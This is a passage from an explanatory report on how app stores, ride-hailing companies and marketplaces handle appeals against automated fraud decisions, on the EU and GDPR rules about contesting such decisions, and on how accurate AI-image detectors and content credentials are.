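A developer can also appeal if Apple removes an app from sale. If Apple closes her account, she must fill in a form asking the board to reinstate her. Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system* lists these routes but mentions no deadline for any of them and no higher body within the company.

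Apple also lets developers suggest changes to the guidelines, but it has no separate route for developers who say it has the facts wrong. A developer whom Apple has mistaken for a fraudster fills in the same form as one who broke a rule and promises to stop.

Some developers complain that they cannot tell whether anyone is reading their appeal. In *Appeal to App Review Board*, a developer who appealed in August 2026 reports getting no case number, and no reply except instructions on how to appeal. *Appeal pending 17 days* (2026) describes an appeal that had received no answer. These are two developers' forum posts, so they don't show how common the problem is.

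People seem to make many of the first decisions about apps. In a statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026), Apple says its AI compares apps and flags suspicious changes in updates so that human reviewers can concentrate on the cases that need them. The statement is about app review, and decisions to close accounts may work differently.

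### Appealing to Google

Google's software can do more without human review. According to Google's *Enforcement Process*, automated models remove some content that breaks the rules, and trained staff review cases that need more context. Google then trains the models on the staff's decisions. If a reviewer believes a false report, the mistake can affect later decisions, much as a forged invoice could in Amazon's library of past appeals.

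Google's penalties increase in steps. If Google rejects an update, the previous version of the app stays available. A removal takes down every version until Google approves a corrected one. A suspension also counts as a strike, and several strikes can lead Google to close the account. When that happens, Google removes all the developer's apps, and the developer loses their users, statistics and ratings.

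Google's *Managing Policy Violations and Appeals* states that the company will reinstate an app if it made an error and also finds that the app complies with its policies. Google warns that its notices may not list every violation, so a developer could disprove the accusation in a notice and still lose the appeal over a violation that the notice left out.

A developer gets one appeal if Google closes their account. Since 28 January 2026, Google's *Account termination appeal time limit* has required developers to file it within 180 days of the closure. Developers whose accounts were closed before that date had until 27 July 2026. A developer who appeals near the end of the period and loses has another 30 days to send new information for a second review.

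Google defends its time limit on appeals by saying that nearly all successful appeals are resolved within six months. That is a fair reason for a limit, but it doesn't help a developer who learns a year later that a former contractor misused her login.

Google also closes accounts related to a closed one, and any account the developer opens later. In its description of the process, it does not explain how it decides that two accounts are related. A developer who once shared a computer with a banned client may have to prove that the two are not in business together, without knowing what linked their accounts.

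### How often developers appeal and win

The 2025 figures come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, and the 2024 figures come from iClarified (2025) and AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown*. The shares are approximate because an appeal in January may concern a decision from the year before.

| | Apps, 2024 | Apps, 2025 | Developer accounts, 2024 | Developer accounts, 2025 |
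|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed or closed | 82,509 | 166,899 | 146,747 | 193,035 |
| Appeals | 26,224 | 26,305 | 8,132 | 10,127 |
| Restored after appeal | 421 | 423 | 225 | 499 |
| Share appealed | 31.8% | 15.8% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| Share of all decisions reversed | 0.51% | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.26% |

In 2025, developers were three times as likely to appeal when Apple removed an app as when it closed an account, but a third as likely to win. Apple therefore reversed almost the same share of removals as of account closures.

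Apple's app removals doubled in a year, while appeals hardly changed. Nearly all the extra removals were for fraud or came under the design guideline, which Apple used in 2025 to remove 72,271 outdated apps. Few developers will appeal the removal of an app they have abandoned. If none of the outdated-app removals were appealed, developers appealed about 28 percent of the other removals. The extra fraud removals did not lead to more appeals either, which is consistent with Apple catching more real fraudsters but also with honest developers giving up.

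Apple cited the fraud clause of its developer agreement for 99.8 percent of the developer accounts it closed. A developer whose notice cited only this clause would have almost no idea what she had to disprove. Apple removed 90,608 apps and closed 192,702 accounts for fraud, so more than half of these accounts can't have had an app removed on that ground. Their owners had little to lose, which helps to explain why so few appealed. Apple (2026) reports that it also turned away more than 138,000 people who tried to enrol as developers, but gives no figures for appeals against those refusals.

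Apple says few appeals succeed because most of the developers who appeal had lost their apps or accounts for fraud or illegality. This is probably true of many of them, but it is circular as a defence of the process, because the appeal is supposed to decide whether there was any fraud. Apple's figures also don't show what share of its mistakes the appeals correct. If Apple wrongly closed one account in a hundred, or about 1,930 accounts, the 499 restorations would have corrected about a quarter of the mistakes. If it wrongly closed only one in 400, they would have corrected nearly all of them.

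App rejections are not always final. Apple rejected 2.1 million of the 9.1 million submissions it reviewed in 2025, and later approved about 387,000 of those. Many of the developers will have fixed the problem first, so these figures don't measure how often Apple overturned its own decisions.

### A locked account and an empty gift card

Apple also closed 40.4 million customer accounts in 2025, but its report does not include how many of those customers appealed or got their accounts back. Losing a customer account can matter a great deal to a developer, who may use the same login for work.

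In December 2025 Paris Buttfield-Addison, an Australian developer who has written more than 20 books on Apple programming, tried to redeem a $500 Apple gift card from a major retailer to pay for online storage. Buttfield-Addison (2025) writes that the code failed, that the retailer thought the number had been compromised and agreed to reissue it, and that Apple locked his account shortly afterwards. AppleInsider's *Locked out* reports that he had used the replacement code before the lock, which his own post does not mention.

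He lost access to his messages, his purchases and terabytes of family photos, and his Apple devices stopped working properly. He also lost the login for his developer account. Apple had flagged the account as closed under the terms of its media services. Support staff would not tell him why, though one suggested the gift card was the cause. When he asked for a more senior review, he was told that this "won't lead to a different outcome". A senior adviser told him to open a new account, but he feared that Apple would link it to the old one and close it too, and that he might lose his developer membership for evading a ban. Another employee suggested he plead his case at Apple's Sydney office.

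He could not use Apple's system for exchanging files with customers, because it requires a working Apple account. The board that hears developers' appeals probably could not have helped him either, since Apple had acted against him as a customer. Friends inside Apple tried to escalate the case and failed. He contacted Australian regulators and ombudsmen, but they take months to assign a case.

Buttfield-Addison published his story of being locked out of his Apple account, and several technology sites covered it. On 14 December someone from Apple's Executive Relations team said they were looking into it. Four days later an employee of that team told him that Apple had fixed the account. The gift card that led to the lockout had apparently been redeemed already, which sounded to him like ordinary gift card tampering, in which a thief copies the code in the shop and spends the money before the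 buyer can. TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Leads to Apple Account Lockout* (2025) and heise online's *Apple account blocked* also report that he got his account back.

Nobody had submitted false evidence against him. The false input was the card itself, which looked valid when he bought it and was empty when he used it. Buttfield-Addison suspects that an automated fraud flag closed the account and that front-line staff could not override it. Apple has not confirmed this, but it would explain what the staff told him. If he is right, the software misread what had happened:

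odds that he was the thief, given that he tried an empty card = odds before × P(tries an empty card | thief) / P(tries an empty card | victim)

A thief who has just emptied a card has no reason to try it again, but the victim almost certainly will. One failed attempt on a used card is therefore evidence that the customer is the victim. A criminal testing long lists of stolen codes will also hit used cards, but he would leave many failed attempts, not just one on an account about 25 years old.

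He had already sent Apple the retailer's receipt, which showed the card's serial number and where he bought it. The receipt was independent evidence because the shop's records could confirm it. Apple presumably also had a record of which account had taken the $500, and when. Comparing the two could have cleared him and would have been simple, but apparently nobody did it until the case reached Executive Relations. As with the Airbnb guest in Manhattan, the company investigated properly only after the press took an interest.

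### The EU's rules for business users

An EU developer in a similar position would have more legal protection. Besides the complaint process and dispute body under the Digital Services Act, she could use the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020. Article 4 requires a store to give reasons when it restricts or closes a business user's account, and normally to give 30 days' notice before closing it. The reasons must refer to the specific facts behind the decision, including the contents of notices from third parties. The Digital Services Act requires less detail. A marketplace that followed Article 4 would have had to tell the cup seller what her rival had alleged. Article 4 makes an exception for users who have repeatedly broken the store's terms, which could cover many of the developers Apple removes.

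Article 11 requires larger stores to handle complaints free of charge and to publish the results. In the five years to July 2025, Apple received 211 complaints under this system and reversed its decision in 22 of them (10 percent). It took an average of four to five days to handle a complaint in each of the last four years. The success rate is higher than for ordinary appeals, but the two are hard to compare because so few developers complained. Developers worldwide filed more than 36,000 ordinary appeals in 2025.

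Apple briefly describes each reversal. In 14 of the 22 cases, the developer had corrected the violation or given Apple a plan or information that dealt with it. In two, the developer cleared up a question or supplied supporting information, and in one, the developer resolved an intellectual property dispute. In the other five, Apple investigated and found evidence in the developer's favour. Those five cases, about 2 percent of all complaints, come closest to the outcome a wrongly accused developer needs. Some of the developers were lucky that Apple had flagged their accounts for closure but not yet closed them.

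A developer who believes that an app infringes her intellectual property rights can file a claim with Apple's legal team, and Apple removed 1,177 apps for this reason in 2025. Apple lists "failure to resolve intellectual property disputes" as a reason for upholding removals, and it restored the one app after the developer resolved the dispute with the other side. If Apple leaves the two sides to settle, a rival with a forged certificate can keep an app out of the store by refusing to agree.

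Article 12 of the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation also requires larger app stores to name at least two mediators in their terms and pay a reasonable share of the cost of mediation. A mediator can't impose a result, but could privately ask Apple what evidence it has.

The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025, arguing that the Digital Services Act had made parts of it redundant, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal would have kept the rules on reasons and complaints until the end of 2032. The member states' May draft, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would keep those two rules with no end date but remove the articles on mediation and on lawsuits by business associations. A later Council note kept this compromise and restored a review every three years.

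The repeal has not become law. The member states agreed their overall negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported that talks with the Parliament could start only once the Parliament had agreed its own position. Until a new law takes effect, developers keep all the rights in the 2019 regulation, including mediation.

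If the member states' position were adopted, developers would lose the only part of the regulation that involves a third party before a case reaches court. They could still take a dispute to a body certified under the Digital Services Act, though the Austrian body has received few App Store cases.

### The Digital Markets Act and Britain

The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms in the EU, offers another route. Since March 2024, Article 6(12) has required Apple and Google to give business users fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to their app stores, and to publish their access conditions and a mechanism for settling disputes. According to the Act's recitals, this mechanism should be independent, easy to use and free.

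This mechanism most obviously suits developers who object to the conditions themselves. A developer who accepts the conditions but disputes Apple's facts could argue that excluding people from the store on false grounds denies them fair access. Whether that argument works will depend on how each company has defined the disputes its mechanism covers.

Göhsl points out that the Digital Markets Act takes its definition of online intermediation services, which include app stores, from the Platform-to-Business Regulation. Repealing the Regulation could therefore leave the Act without that definition. The Commission's proposal would have kept the definition only until the end of 2032, while the member states' draft keeps it indefinitely.

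Britain has relied on commitments from Apple and Google. In October 2025 its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, gave both companies "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which allows it to impose rules of conduct on them. In February 2026 it announced that both had instead offered commitments, including one to review apps in a fair, objective and transparent way. Transparent review would help a developer if it means that the company tells her which facts it relied on, but a fair review based on false information would still go against her.

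### Refunds for app purchases

Refunds follow a separate procedure in which the developer has less say. Customers request refunds for App Store purchases from Apple, which decides whether to grant them. For many in-app purchases, Apple notifies the developer's server of the request. The developer then has 12 hours to send information, such as whether the app delivered the content and how much of it the customer has used, if the customer has agreed to share this. The developer can also say whether they would prefer Apple to grant or refuse the refund. Apple tells the developer the outcome but offers no way to appeal it.

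On Google Play, customers can generally ask Google for a refund within 48 hours of buying. After that, Google usually refers them to the developer, who can grant the refund directly.

Usage data is better evidence than most sellers of physical goods have. If a customer says that the 500 coins he bought in a game never arrived, the developer's log can show that he spent 480 of them. But Apple can't see what happened on the developer's server, so it has to trust the log, much as a bank often has to trust a merchant's device records in a chargeback. Because of the 12-hour limit, a developer in practice needs a program to send the answer. If she hasn't set one up, Apple decides without her evidence.

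## Drivers accused of fraud and the GDPR right to contest

Buttfield-Addison got his Apple account back, but Apple never confirmed that software had flagged him as a fraudster. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola who had lost work or pay over suspected fraud went to court to find out how the software had assessed them. They relied on the GDPR rather than the companies' own appeal procedures. Both companies run their European business through Dutch firms, so British drivers could sue in Amsterdam.

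### What Articles 15 and 22 give a person

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out three conditions for this right to apply in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). There must be a decision, software alone must make it, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them about as seriously. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment without any human involvement.

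If all three conditions hold, the company may make the decision by software alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the result. Closing a driver's account easily meets the third condition because the driver loses income.

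Article 15 lets people obtain the data a company holds about them. For automated decisions, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The company has a month to answer and can take two more for complex requests, so the answer may arrive after eBay's or PayPal's deadline for an appeal.

Only individuals have these rights, so the cup seller could use them if she trades under her own name, but not on behalf of a limited company.

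### Two employees who had to agree

According to *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the first ruling in the case, Uber's risk team used software to look for possible fraud and closed an account only if two employees agreed. Uber told four drivers by message that it had closed their accounts for fraud and would not reopen them. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done, according to *Uber judgment*, an article by the law firm BDK Advokati.

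The first court accepted that people had made the decisions, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked rulings. Uber had not spoken to three of the drivers or given them another chance to tell their side. Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner assisted the drivers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

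The fourth driver, who had received an explanation, lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account. According to BDK Advokati, the court therefore found real human involvement plausible. That is a fairly low standard, since an interviewer who had already decided to close the account might also meet it.

The drivers in this case had asked for information, not to get their accounts back. Uber objected that the information contained trade secrets about how it fights fraud. This objection has some merit, because a dishonest driver who knew which patterns the software looks for could avoid them. But according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court held that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold what the drivers needed to understand the decisions.

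Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The money went to two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023). The court rejected Uber's request to cap the daily penalties. This appears to be the last reported ruling in the dispute.

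In an earlier, separate case, the Amsterdam court went further and ordered Uber on 14 April 2021 to reinstate drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). It treated the dismissals as solely automated decisions that should be annulled. But Uber had not defended the case, so the court gave a default judgment without testing the drivers' account of how Uber made its decisions.

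The Ola drivers had already partly won in the lower court, which found that software alone had decided some of their wage penalties. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that, as far as he knew, no court had previously found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22. According to WageIndicator, the drivers asked on appeal about Ola's "fraud probability score", their earnings profiles and how the company allocated trips. The third case was about how Uber matches drivers with passengers, sets fares and calculates ratings. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), notes that the appeal court granted most of the requests for information across the three cases.

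Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023) describes the rulings as a sweeping victory. The group brought the cases on behalf of members of a British drivers' union and the driver in Portugal, so it has an interest in reading them generously. The court did not find that any of the drivers was innocent of fraud.

### How to recognise a symbolic review

It is hard to tell from the results alone whether a company's reviewers really check the software's decisions. Suppose the software flags 100 drivers, five of whom are innocent. Reviewers who approve everything will close 100 accounts, while careful reviewers who catch four of the five mistakes will close 96. In both cases, the company could truthfully report that its staff agree with the software at least 96% of the time.

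The Amsterdam court's question about whether Uber had heard the driver is more useful, because a driver can supply facts that are not in the file. A company can't avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

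Requiring two employees to agree protects drivers against only some errors. If each employee independently misses half of the software's mistakes, only a quarter get past both. But when the trip record itself is false, having a second employee read it adds almost no protection.

### When a score counts as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a woman identified as OQ was unable to get a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data and delete some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its clients decided whom to lend to.

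The CJEU rejected that argument. A low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, since it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not have explained it, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, read this as placing the duties under Article 22 on the company that makes the score, if lenders rely heavily on that score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on how the German court described the banks' behaviour, so a score that banks treat as one factor among many might not fall under the article. The barristers at Cloisters, in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, note that the words "based solely" had long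 worried lawyers, presumably because companies could avoid the article by adding a nominal human step.

The ruling was about credit, but the same test can apply to the scores that marketplaces and card networks use. The answers below are inferences, because none of the rulings above dealt with such a score.

| Score | Does it largely settle the outcome? | Does it seriously affect a person? | Article 22 |
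|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's fraud flag, confirmed without hearing the driver | Yes | Yes | Applies |
| Marketplace score that leads to closing a sole trader's account | Yes, if staff nearly always follow it | Usually | Probably applies |
| Marketplace score that approves a £20 refund | Often | Rarely | Probably does not |
| Card network score that makes a bank refuse one payment | Depends on the bank's own checks | Rarely | Probably does not |
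| Card network score that makes a bank block a cardholder's account | Depends on the bank's own checks | Often | Possibly |

A marketplace usually calculates the score and closes the account itself, so it can't argue, as SCHUFA did, that another company made the decision. It can argue that its staff decided, but that argument depends on whether they do more than confirm the score.

The card networks look more like SCHUFA. A bank that receives a fraud score from a network may not know how the network calculated it. If the bank blocks nearly every customer above a certain score, the CJEU's concern about a gap in legal protection applies. But banks can also consider their customers' history, and a bank that does so relies less on the score. Article 22 also lets member states authorise automated decisions by law, and the GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a reason to do so.

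The right to contest is weakest for refund decisions. A fruit seller could lose a hundred refund disputes over 20 yuan each, or the European equivalent, without any single decision having a serious enough effect to qualify. It is unclear whether a court would consider their combined effect. The software may also base its decision on the buyer's record, while the seller's right of access covers only data about herself.

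Even when Article 22 doesn't apply, the cup seller might be able to request the photo as her personal data under Article 15, provided that showing it to her does not infringe the buyer's rights. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that information can be a person's data because of its purpose or effect, so an examiner's comments are also the candidate's data. A photo that a marketplace uses to take money from a named seller arguably meets that test.

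### What an explanation must contain

The next CJEU case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the assessment or justify its refusal to do so, but the firm gave her no further information.

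The information the firm had already given CK looked false. According to the judgment, available on BAILII, it showed that she had very good credit. The profile used for the phone operator must have shown the opposite. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the firm should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges that produce each value. The expert thought the firm should also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the explanation.

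*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its ruling, explains that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people can't understand one. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For example, a driver could learn that the software would not have flagged the account if three particular trips had looked normal, and would then know which records to dispute.

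The expert's list would have let CK check whether the explanation was true. The short, plain-language explanation the CJEU wanted is easier to follow but also easier to invent. The CJEU left part of the checking to the authorities. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

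A company in Uber's position now has a clearer procedure than in 2023. It can show a judge how its fraud software works without showing every driver, but it can't keep that information entirely secret.

### New rules for platform work and AI

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes beyond Article 22 for drivers, couriers and others who work through an app. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. The company must have enough staff to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override the software. It may not dismiss or punish them for doing so.

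Workers also get an explanation of decisions that software made or supported, so a company can't avoid the duty by having an employee approve the software's proposal. Workers can discuss the facts with a contact person, and they must receive written reasons for an account closure no later than the day it takes effect. If they ask for a review, the company has two weeks to give a precise answer in writing.

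The four Uber drivers would have benefited from these rules, since three of them received no specific reasons and had no chance to give their side. The directive does not cover services whose main purpose is to share assets or let private individuals resell goods, so it does not protect a Vinted seller or an Airbnb guest.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a company bases a seriously harmful decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The company must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Software that helps decide whether to end a working relationship is on the high-risk list, so a driver could use Article 86, but a seller whose marketplace listing disappears probably could not. The list includes credit scoring but expressly leaves out AI for detecting financial fraud, which would exclude most card fraud scores.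 Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

The starting date of Article 86 of the AI Act has become uncertain. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU gave final approval to changes to the Act in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, lists new dates for a related duty, in Article 26(11), to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and it is not clear that a driver can rely on it before the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect.

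### Should the EU loosen Article 22?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package that would also repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation. The new text would permit solely automated decisions in the three situations that are now exceptions. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. People would keep the rights to human intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision.

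The law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* presents the change as a clarification. There is a reasonable case for the change. A marketplace can't prove that software is strictly necessary to decide a claim about a cup, since an employee could look at the photo, but it couldn't employ enough people to look closely at every photo. If the present wording makes automation risky, companies have a reason to add a nominal reviewer and insist that people decide, and the people affected may then lose the rights that go with an automated decision. Companies would have less reason to do this if they could automate lawfully.

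Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already allows most automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, including a way to contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal gives up a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, makes a similar objection and thinks the change would make automated decisions easier. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU described Article 22 as a ban that applies without the individual having to invoke it. If automated decisions were allowed by default, people might have to challenge each one themselves, and most people who lose a small sum don't. The proposal's wording on necessity also matters, because a company that can automate whenever it has a contract could justify nearly any decision about its own users.

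The member states have resisted the proposal. By spring 2026 their draft compromise no longer contained the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. White's list of the main GDPR amendments in the position the member states agreed in October does not include Article 22. The employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules") that the package had moved in entirely the wrong direction, but its criticism was about simplification in general.

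The change could still return. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection", 2026).

### Would these rights expose a false record?

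Suppose an Uber driver takes a passenger through a long tunnel, and the phone loses its signal. The trip record shows that the car never moved, and the software flags the trip as invented. Under Article 15, the driver can obtain the record and notice the mistake. In the notation of Freiesleben and colleagues, an explanation of the software describes *p̂* and *τ*, and the access right shows the facts on file, *x̃*, but neither establishes the true facts, *x*.

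Besides access, the GDPR lets drivers demand that Uber correct inaccurate data (Article 16) and restrict its use of disputed data while it verifies their accuracy (Article 18). Article 5 requires companies to keep data accurate and to be able to demonstrate this. A lawyer could argue from these articles that Uber must check a disputed record before relying on it, but they do not specify what kind of check. Uber could ask the passenger, compare data from the passenger's and driver's phones, or merely reread its own log.

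A company can also reply that its record is correct. A log can accurately record that the phone reported no movement even though the car was moving, and a file can accurately record a passenger's false complaint that the driver asked for cash. In the second case, correcting the data means adding the driver's denial while the complaint stays on file.

The driver would have a better chance with independent evidence, such as a toll operator's record of the car entering and leaving the tunnel. The passenger's location data would also help, but it belongs to someone else, so Uber could give it to a judge or the data protection authority instead of the driver. The judge might see the proof the driver needs, if somebody knows to ask for it. The three Uber drivers who received vague messages could not have said which trip to check.

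CK was in a better position because she had two contradictory results. Dun & Bradstreet's own information rated her credit as very good, but the phone company had turned her down based on the firm's assessment. She could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the error lay in her data, the calculation or the explanation. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court had first decided in her favour.

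## Proposals for catching false evidence and making AI decisions contestable

Drivers and sellers who get to see a false record or photo still have to prove it is false. Most proposals for helping them involve testing the evidence better, keeping a fuller record of the decision, or changing what happens on appeal.

### Image detectors

An image detector is software that estimates whether AI made or edited a picture. Specialised detectors look for statistical traces that image generators leave in the pixels. General-purpose language models that accept pictures can also flag scenes that make no sense.

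Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photos of typical dispute evidence, such as cracked screens, spoiled food and receipts, and had six image generators make a counterpart to each. They asked 136 people without forensic training to judge 20 pictures apiece. The participants were right 64.8 percent of the time, and did no better than chance on the two strongest generators. They also mistook 35.8 percent of the real photos for AI images, including 51.3 percent of the real receipts, often because they saw creases and warped paper as signs of AI. Slower answers were less accurate, presumably because people spent longer on the pictures they found hard.

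By contrast, four language models that were current in late 2025 never called a real photo fake, but they caught only 44 percent of the fakes, and only 6 percent of those from the generator whose images were hardest to detect. Three specialised detectors caught between 0 and 9 percent of the fakes. Running several language models together adds little, because they tend to miss the same pictures. All four missed the same 38.8 percent of the fakes, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent. People and models are less likely to make the same mistakes, so combining them helps, but both were wrong on the same 15.2 percent of the images.

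These fakes were wholly generated, but a cheat who has the cup can photograph it and have software add a crack, which leaves most of the picture genuine. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for photos in marketplace reviews, the best version of which flagged only 142 of 368 such local edits. An earlier version had scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. Its score fell to 0.7254 when the researchers saved the fake pictures in the same file format as the real ones, because it had mostly learned to tell one format from the other. The final version was much steadier, but for a third of the images its verdict still depended on how the file was compressed.

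Kuturin and colleagues also point out that an honest buyer who receives only a verdict has nothing to answer on appeal. They tested heat maps, which highlight the part of a picture that supposedly led to the verdict, by removing the highlighted area and checking whether the detector's score fell. On edited images, twelve of seventeen mapping methods did better than a random map that ignored the detector, but on wholly generated images only eight did. They do not claim that any map explains the detector faithfully, and they did not test whether the maps help a reviewer.

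*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to real use. It contains 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photos. In one of the fakes, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photo and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. The best of 24 systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6 percent of the genuine photos. Ten specialised visual detectors caught an average of 28 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the genuine photos. Many of the images concern public affairs and conflict, so the rates may differ for dispute evidence such as photos of broken cups.

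### How many honest buyers a detector flags

Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 refund claims with photos, and 200 of the photos are forged. Its detector catches 90 percent of the forged claims, far more than anything in the studies above, and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 180 forged claims and 490 honest ones, so 73 percent of the buyers it flags are honest. The detector classifies about 95 percent of all claims correctly, but honest claims outnumber forged ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

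Putting the measured rates into the same example gives these results:

| Who checks the 10,000 photos | Forged claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rates from Yu and colleagues | 120 | 154 | 56% |
| Average of ten visual detectors, Yu and colleagues | 55 | 1,137 | 95% |
| Untrained people, rates from Tan and colleagues | 131 | 3,508 | 96% |
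| Average of four language models, Tan and colleagues | 88 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row comes from a test on only 200 real photos. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5 percent, which would mean false alarms for as many as 147 honest buyers.

If the marketplace refuses every claim that the assumed detector flags, it prevents 180 wrongful refunds but wrongly denies refunds to 490 buyers. Those buyers must then appeal, and most will have nothing to send except the photo the detector flagged.

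A flag does much less harm if it only leads to a request to send the cup back. Suppose each return costs £4 in postage and handling, and the cup cost £20. Requiring a return for all 10,000 claims would cost £40,000 and stop £4,000 of fraud. Requiring one only for the 670 flagged claims would cost £2,680 and stop £3,600. With Gemini's measured rates, the marketplace would spend £1,096 to stop £2,400 of fraud, but with the average visual detector it would spend £4,768 to stop £1,100. A detector that is far too inaccurate to decide claims can therefore still be good enough to choose whom to ask for more evidence. These figures assume that no cheat smashes the cup before returning it, so they overstate the fraud stopped in every case.

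### Credentials for genuine photos

Other proposals are meant to prove where a genuine photo came from. The best known is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera or program attaches a signed record, called a content credential, to the file. The record can include what device made the picture, when and where, and how it was edited. Software can then check whether anyone has changed the record.

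A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it, but not that its statements are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) and *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) both stress. An ordinary signing program on a phone that its owner controls will sign any picture the owner feeds it. *Signing Right Away* (2025) therefore argues for signing in the camera's hardware. Even with such a camera, a buyer could photograph a fake picture on a screen or a cup he broke himself.

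*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes more basic faults. A photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. The researchers also changed the date on one signed photo and the location on another, from a Google phone, and the checking software did not detect either change. Date and location matter in a damage claim. An Airbnb host's photo, for example, proves little unless the host took it after the guest's stay. The researchers call the standard promising but advise against using it for legal evidence yet. Google's phone and a January 2026 version of the standard now include some of their suggestions.

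A marketplace would also have to check the credential as soon as a photo arrives, because compressing or converting the file breaks the link between the record and the picture. It would then have to decide how to treat photos without credentials. Treating them as suspicious would burden everyone with an older phone, but otherwise a cheat could strip out the credential.

Watermarks, such as the one reported in the toilet photo from Tasmania, instead mark the fakes. Finding one is strong evidence that AI was used, but a missing watermark is only weak evidence that a photo is real. Tan and colleagues explain that some generators people can run on their own computers add no watermark, and that repainting a picture slightly with another model removes it.

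### Searches, codes and returns

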